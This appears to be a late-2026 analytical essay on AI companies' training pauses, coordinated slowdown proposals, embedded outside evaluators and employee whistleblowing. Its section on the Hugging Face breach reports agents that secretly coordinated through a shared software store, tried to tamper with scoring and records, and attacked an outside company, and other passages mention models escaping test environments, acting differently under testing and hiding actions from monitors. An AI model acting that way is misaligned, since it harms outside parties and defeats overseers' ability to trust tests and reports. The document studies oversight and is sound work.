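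People can use the time to study a model before it influences the design of its successor. Fourteen days isn't long for that, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety research and capability research, and that Amodei's essay mentions no outside check on which jobs use the new model. That line is often unclear. For example, a tool that finds errors in a training environment makes the resulting model safer and usually more capable.

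### How much of a lead is six weeks?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", given how close the companies are. If Anthropic leads an American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about 46% of that lead. It would use up about 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, or 12% of a twelve-month lead.

These percentages assume that rivals continue at full speed and that Anthropic's progress stops completely. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also kept releasing finished models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The actual loss is therefore smaller than 46% of a three-month lead, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

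Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had recently decided to delay pretraining by more than a month. thezvi concluded from the same prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but considered the rest of its pacing plan useless unless the whole industry joined. The delay is consistent with that reading if Anthropic was willing to take a limited delay to fix its security but not to slow down indefinitely while others continued.

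Investors could therefore have read about most of the delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, according to Tech Trenches. But index funds had to buy the stock by that day's close, so the timing doesn't show that the delay caused the rise.

### Google and Meta

On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. KTVU reported that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had attacked another company during testing by Irregular, a security firm, because a misconfiguration had given the model internet access.

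Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. It also describes a critic who complained that Google was not slowing down while Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government to intervene. United Daily News reports that Google shelved an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, but that alone is weak evidence of caution, since companies also drop models that are disappointing or late.

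Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). However, he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta was further from the frontier than Anthropic or OpenAI, so it had less of a lead to lose, but a delay could still have put it further behind.

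### Most of the pauses followed an incident

The table compares the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some entries in the last column are inferred from how each company described the limits of its pause.

| Decision | Trigger | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | The model's dangerous abilities | February to June | Internal use |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Smaller runs, other research, customer products |
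| OpenAI slows Astra | Possible critical cyber capabilities | Until release began on 3 September | Some tasks, under stricter security |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Claude's break-ins at outside organisations | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | September escape, by OpenAI's account | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models |
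| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | No new date announced at the time | Access to the first Astra |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher internal standard | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models |

The three broad training pauses all followed an incident, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra eight days after the September escape. Even the Astra slowdown came less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. After an incident, a company has practical reasons to stop. It has to find the fault, it may face lawsuits and investigations, and its staff are worried. These pauses are therefore poor evidence of what a company would do if its researchers predicted a serious danger but nothing had gone wrong. Mythos and the November delay are better evidence, but both come from the same company.

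The companies also supplied most of the facts. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, though nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. But a training run can also be delayed because chips arrive late or engineers find a bug, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from a delay made out of caution. Even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic's data, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative about the company's pace.

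Companies also have more reason to announce a pause than a decision to carry on after a warning, so the known cases probably make them look more cautious than a full record would.

### Would a company slow down if its rivals did?

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. In the table, A's result comes first, and higher numbers are better for the company. The numbers are invented to show the difference between two situations that call for different remedies.

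| A's choice | B's choice | Results if racing always pays | Results if slowing together is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | Race | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Race | Slow | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Race | Race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If racing is always the better choice, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing when B slows, and 2 by racing and 1 by slowing when B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does little good here, because each company gains by breaking it. But if a government fined a company more than one point for racing, slowing would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

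The last column describes an assurance game, in which companies fear an accident enough to prefer slowing together over winning. A now slows if it expects B to slow (4 instead of 3), but still races if it expects B to race (2 instead of 1). If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If slowing alone were worth −2 instead of 1, A would need to be more than 80% confident that B will slow. Reliable information about B could give A that confidence without any fine.

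More rivals make this harder. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and each is 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

OpenAI's public statements fit the assurance game. The company said in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for dropping its pledge to pause. But a company that intended to race anyway would also have reason to give this explanation, because it sounds better than admitting that intention.

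Amodei calls a full pause of AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because AI has great benefits. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) criticizes Amodei for not saying whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. He evidently does want a slowdown that covers all the leading companies, which is a much smaller request.

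Amodei also argues that a company can benefit from slowing down alone. When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Something like this may have happened in September, when OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than losing months of training, and Google's releases that autumn suggest the effect has limits.

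Anthropic delayed pretraining without assurance that its rivals would follow. In both columns, a company that expects its rivals to race should race too. The delay was probably worthwhile for Anthropic whatever its rivals did, because a thief who copied its weights could erase its lead. Companies can be expected to take precautions that protect their own business, so a longer delay that mainly protected other people would be a harder test of their willingness to slow down.

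### Proposals for shared limits

In November, OpenAI's leaders made two proposals for a coordinated slowdown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist asked developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone, and then they could move on to the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

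OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. On its main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A later model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the later model about 47%. OpenAI's Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%.

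Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for limiting general progress, since a threshold for cyberattacks cannot catch a danger nobody has listed. Pachocki also thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring would improve fast enough to keep up.

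However, OpenAI's chief scientist did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

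The gains that perplexity misses can also be very large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, so a limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress. Perplexity may still be a better basis for a limit than computing power, as a METR employee writing in a personal capacity argued, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. But an agreement would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions at least as much as perplexity.

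Altman and Brockman published a broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. These limits would apply even to a system that behaved exactly as intended, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and humans become more capable.

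OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and wants every frontier developer to make the same commitment, according to NDTV Profit. But the post includes no numerical limit or timetable, as Tech Trenches notes. By publishing its perplexity scores, OpenAI has given rivals some of the information that companies in an assurance game need, but it has offered nothing that would stop a company that always gains by racing.

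If every company waits 90 days before using a new model for research, the leader stays roughly as far ahead as before, but if every company must stop at the same capability level, the leader stops first and the others catch up. Companies near the front therefore have a reason to prefer waiting periods, while those behind have a reason to prefer fixed limits. Amodei's plan includes both, but the companies would still have to agree on where to set the first limit, and each knows roughly how close its own models are to any proposed limit.

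## Can outside evaluators see enough to check a company?

Companies could agree on a shared limit only if outsiders could check how close each company's models were to it. Outsiders already test finished models, review the reports in which companies argue that their risks are low, investigate incidents, and work inside companies as embedded evaluators with continuing access to systems and staff.

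| Work | What outsiders can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | What the model does in their tests | Problems during training; models the company never releases |
| Reviewing a risk report | The company's argument and some of the private evidence for it | Evidence the company did not collect or did not share |
| Investigating an incident | Detailed records of one failure | Events outside the agreed scope; failures nobody noticed |
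| Working inside the company | Models in training, internal documents, conversations with staff | Whatever the company keeps off limits or the team has no time to read |

### Testing a finished model

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. Evaluators can also test some models without the company's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several such tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

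These tests reveal little about what happens before a model is finished. METR published a summary of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and about two weeks later agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Only about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol. The rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to turn into a product, so a release test would not have covered it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argued in September that testing the final version could not have caught such a problem. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted deeper access for itself, but the research model's role in the attack supports it.

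### Reviewing a risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic also shared unpublished material with METR for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR criticised the sample size of the staff survey behind the argument, and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI could do all of it. Six months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while people still ran the research, which supported this objection.

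A reviewer can therefore find a gap in an argument without seeing everything inside the company. But the review appeared on 8 May, more than two months after the report, and by then Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos model. METR's reviews of two sections of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November.

METR has also written a risk report itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything. That schedule deals with the timing problem, but each company still decided which of its private information the public could read.

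### Investigating the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The agreed scope was seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose.

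The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Its creators estimate that the intended method cannot work in 30 to 40% of the tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to replace the target programs, alter the records or interfere with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

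METR's timeline also raises questions about OpenAI's staff. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the same software store and were using it to exchange messages. Their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and switched to a clean copy of the store. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next evening agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI had evidently not closed the route they used to communicate.

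The investigators could not pursue this much further because the scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and a later episode, between 13 and 19 July, in which agents compromised part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the outside investigators' 91-page analysis. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check it. The public therefore has a detailed independent account of what the agents did, but very little independent evidence about why staff restarted the tests.

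OpenAI supplied all the records. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much broader set, which the investigators estimated gave them a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. They could not read it all themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors in this analysis and could not rule out that Sol had sometimes misled it.

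OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, except a general description of the scope and terms. METR said that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a cut. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. Any investigator who depends on invitations will face the same pressure, so METR deserves credit for admitting it.

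A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for something similar, with independent researchers leading or reviewing investigations of the worst incidents and able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

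### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators might notice such problems before they become incidents. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment.

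Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic fears that details of a model's design could leak, since evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it will generally share those details, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, so colleagues on other projects with Anthropic cannot see their work.

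Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- **Tier one:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Tier two:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some of it, and they can object publicly to the redactions.
- **Tier three:** evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in tier two. METR is in this tier.

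Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can only require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR found that a monitoring tool missed half of all sabotage attempts, Anthropic might remove the figure because it would help attackers. METR could still report that the tool was inadequate and that it disagreed with the redaction. Readers would learn about the problem and the dispute, but they couldn't judge whether the redaction was justified.

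SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in tier one. It published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Controlling publication makes sense here because the details could help someone build a weapon. But SecureBio also needs approval to publish a conclusion that is merely embarrassing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

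The consulting company Accenture has a larger commercial stake than METR. Its AI business, Faculty, will try to break models' safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand this kind of work. When they announced the deal in September, Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, but in October it said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic's own criteria call for evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits those criteria better than Accenture does, because Accenture plans to invest jointly with Anthropic.

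### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its scheme on 16 November. It calls the outsiders "embedded assessors", and each organisation has a particular job, as ITPro and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe:

| Organisation | What it will assess |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
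| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; under a preliminary agreement, also OpenAI's monitoring |
| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs after the first stage of training |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems |

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and produce two reports. They will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that someone would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI would need all four to be true for a safety case based on the model being unlikely to cause harm.

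For this work, Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that include the models' reasoning and rewards. It can also question partly trained models. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

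The rules on publication are similar. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal simply because a conclusion is unwelcome. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

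Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a weekend to finish a training run. If the logs show a gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo has no such logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could refuse, and Apollo could then report the refusal and how that limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

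### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September, Altman endorsed "independent evaluators with employee-like access" and promised that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. The November terms don't meet that description. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a problem is unlikely to raise it with the assessors under those conditions.

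Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly. Korbak was in dispute with OpenAI, but he had been its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked.

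OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, stressed that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. METR does have deep access, since it can examine partly trained versions of an unreleased model and set its own priorities within the chosen run.

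Mowshowitz thinks the scheme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, which its announcement mentioned, but not Altman's promise, which it left out. That seems right, since OpenAI has given some outsiders valuable access for particular projects but has not yet given any of them access like an employee's. It could still do so in a later phase.

### Are they like bank examiners?

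Anthropic defends its scheme by comparing it to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous decisions early. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. The differences matter most for the evaluators' independence. In the table, the companies' power to end the arrangements is inferred from their having entered them voluntarily.

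| Question | Embedded AI evaluators | American bank examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The AI company | The regulator |
| Who pays them? | Donors, in METR's case; commercial arrangements are also possible | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks |
| Who lets them in? | The company, by agreement | The bank, because the law requires it |
| Who edits their findings? | The company can require or request redactions | The regulator, which usually keeps findings on individual banks secret |
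| Who can dismiss them? | The company can end the arrangement or decline to renew it | The regulator |

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it accepts free use of the models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR therefore depends on companies much more for access than for money. Goodfire is itself a company, and Mowshowitz thinks its work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

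Companies have a reason to limit access, since a leak could harm them badly. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators can bargain too, because once a chief executive has publicly promised independent evaluators, the company needs reputable organisations to agree to its terms. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

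In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs uses the banking comparison against Anthropic. He argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks have teams of resident examiners and procedures that have been examined for decades. There is one METR evaluator for roughly every 880 Anthropic employees. Evaluators with an employee's access would also have as many documents to read as an employee does, and would spend most of their time keeping up.

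That ratio exaggerates the problem because it counts employees, such as sales staff, whose work METR doesn't need to check. A small team can also find important faults, but it can't safely conclude that none remain. The number of evaluators hardly matters if the six report that a safeguard failed, but if they report finding nothing wrong, readers need to know how much they examined. Krell sensibly suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

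Unlike bank examiners, METR can tell the public what its embedded evaluators find. But it can't order Anthropic to change anything, whereas bank regulators can order banks to make changes. That power helps only if regulators use it. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### What has followed from the published work

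Neither Anthropic's tier-three scheme nor OpenAI's November scheme appears to have produced a published assessment by the end of November 2026, so the best evidence comes from earlier projects that gave outsiders similar access for a limited time.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Both researchers had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Earlier in the year, a METR employee did a similar three-week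 exercise at Anthropic and also found several vulnerabilities.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The exercise probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but other companies with similar systems learned little that would help them fix their own.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research had more public effect. Anthropic's McCandlish pointed out that it was a separate project that began well before the embedded scheme. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR could include unreleased models, so its estimate was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for its Haiku 5.5 model.

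In remarks quoted by thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy. The report therefore gave outsiders a specific reason to ask whether the company was following its policy. It's harder to credit the report with Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, because the October prospectus had already disclosed that decision. METR had been working with the company since August, and its private findings could have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence that they did.

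### Bodies with powers of their own

An evaluator's findings matter more if the company has to act on them. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people can post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must comply when the board orders it to restore or remove a post, but it may reject the board's broader recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part.

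They argue that AI companies should set up similar bodies, with funding the company can't withdraw and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The bodies would publish reasons for their decisions, and the company would have to respond. These protections would solve several of the problems in the table above. For example, a board member with a fixed term would keep the job after criticising the company, while an embedded evaluator might lose access.

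Meta's Oversight Board is a limited precedent for a board that rules on AI model releases. The Oversight Board can usually understand a disputed post by reading it, and Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post later. A release board would need technical evidence from inside the company and would have to decide before the harm occurred, so it would need embedded evaluators or investigators of its own. The Oversight Board's binding power also covers individual posts rather than the design of Meta's products, so Meta has given up less control than an AI company would if it let a board block a release.

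Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, for late 2026 or early 2027. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), citing The Information, reports that it would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public safety commitments and help developers test models before release. The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to lead it. They intend it to operate independently of government. When the article was published, they were still considering whether it should assess models itself.

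Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body backed by the US government and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises stockbrokers. That authority can fine or expel its members, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. The new body would have no such power over a company that didn't join, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

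The authority could still make evaluators more independent of its member companies. If members paid into a common fund and the authority assigned evaluators to each company, no company could choose its own evaluator or drop one whose report it disliked. Members would have to commit in advance to giving up that choice, and the reported plans do not include such a commitment.

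## Can employees act as a check?

Employees already have access to the company, so nobody has to negotiate it for them. An engineer who runs a test can read the model's logs the same day, while a director sees management's summary and a regulator may learn nothing until after an incident. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that OpenAI staff raised concerns about security and monitoring with executives before some agents escaped their test environments.

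Governments can struggle to get such information later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. He complained that the company had answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively. An employee could at least have told his investigators which documents to ask for.

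### What a worried employee can do

| Action | What it can achieve | Cost to the employee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object internally | Managers fix the problem before it does harm | Standing with managers, possibly the job | Managers can ignore it |
| Refuse the work | Delays a project that needs this person's skills | Pay, and shares not yet earned | The company can give the task to someone else |
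| Report confidentially | Brings in directors or a government agency | Exposure, if the company works out who reported | The recipient may have no power to act |
| Speak publicly | Puts pressure on the company from outside | Dismissal, or a lawsuit for breach of confidence | The evidence usually has to stay secret |
| Resign | Deprives the company of a skilled person and draws attention | Pay, and shares not yet earned | The employee loses sight of what happens next |

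An employee who objects internally depends on the people they are criticising. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, claims that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about the safety of its Grok chatbot. He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders on the subject (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He sued in June 2026.

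It is very hard to prove why a company dismissed someone, because the company holds most of the records. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts.

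Resignations and public criticism at OpenAI in 2024 had mixed results. In May, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by people known for their concern about safety, including two whom the company had reportedly dismissed. Jan Leike, who resigned, had co-led a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. He said the team struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI closed the team the week he resigned.

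Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. This time OpenAI backed down after press coverage and said it would release former staff from such agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, gave OpenAI credit for changing its policy on non-disparagement but noted that staff could still fear being fired and sued, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports. Former staff could now criticize the company publicly, but they still had to keep its information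 confidential, including most of the evidence for their criticism.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating a leak.

The *Wall Street Journal* later described the investigation in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected the three of giving details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called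 the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

The researchers had good reasons to talk to outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, on which Greenblatt also worked. Balesni had written a proposal that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's written reasoning from people. The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

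| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a normal security practice |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
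| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and ignored her request to end it; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

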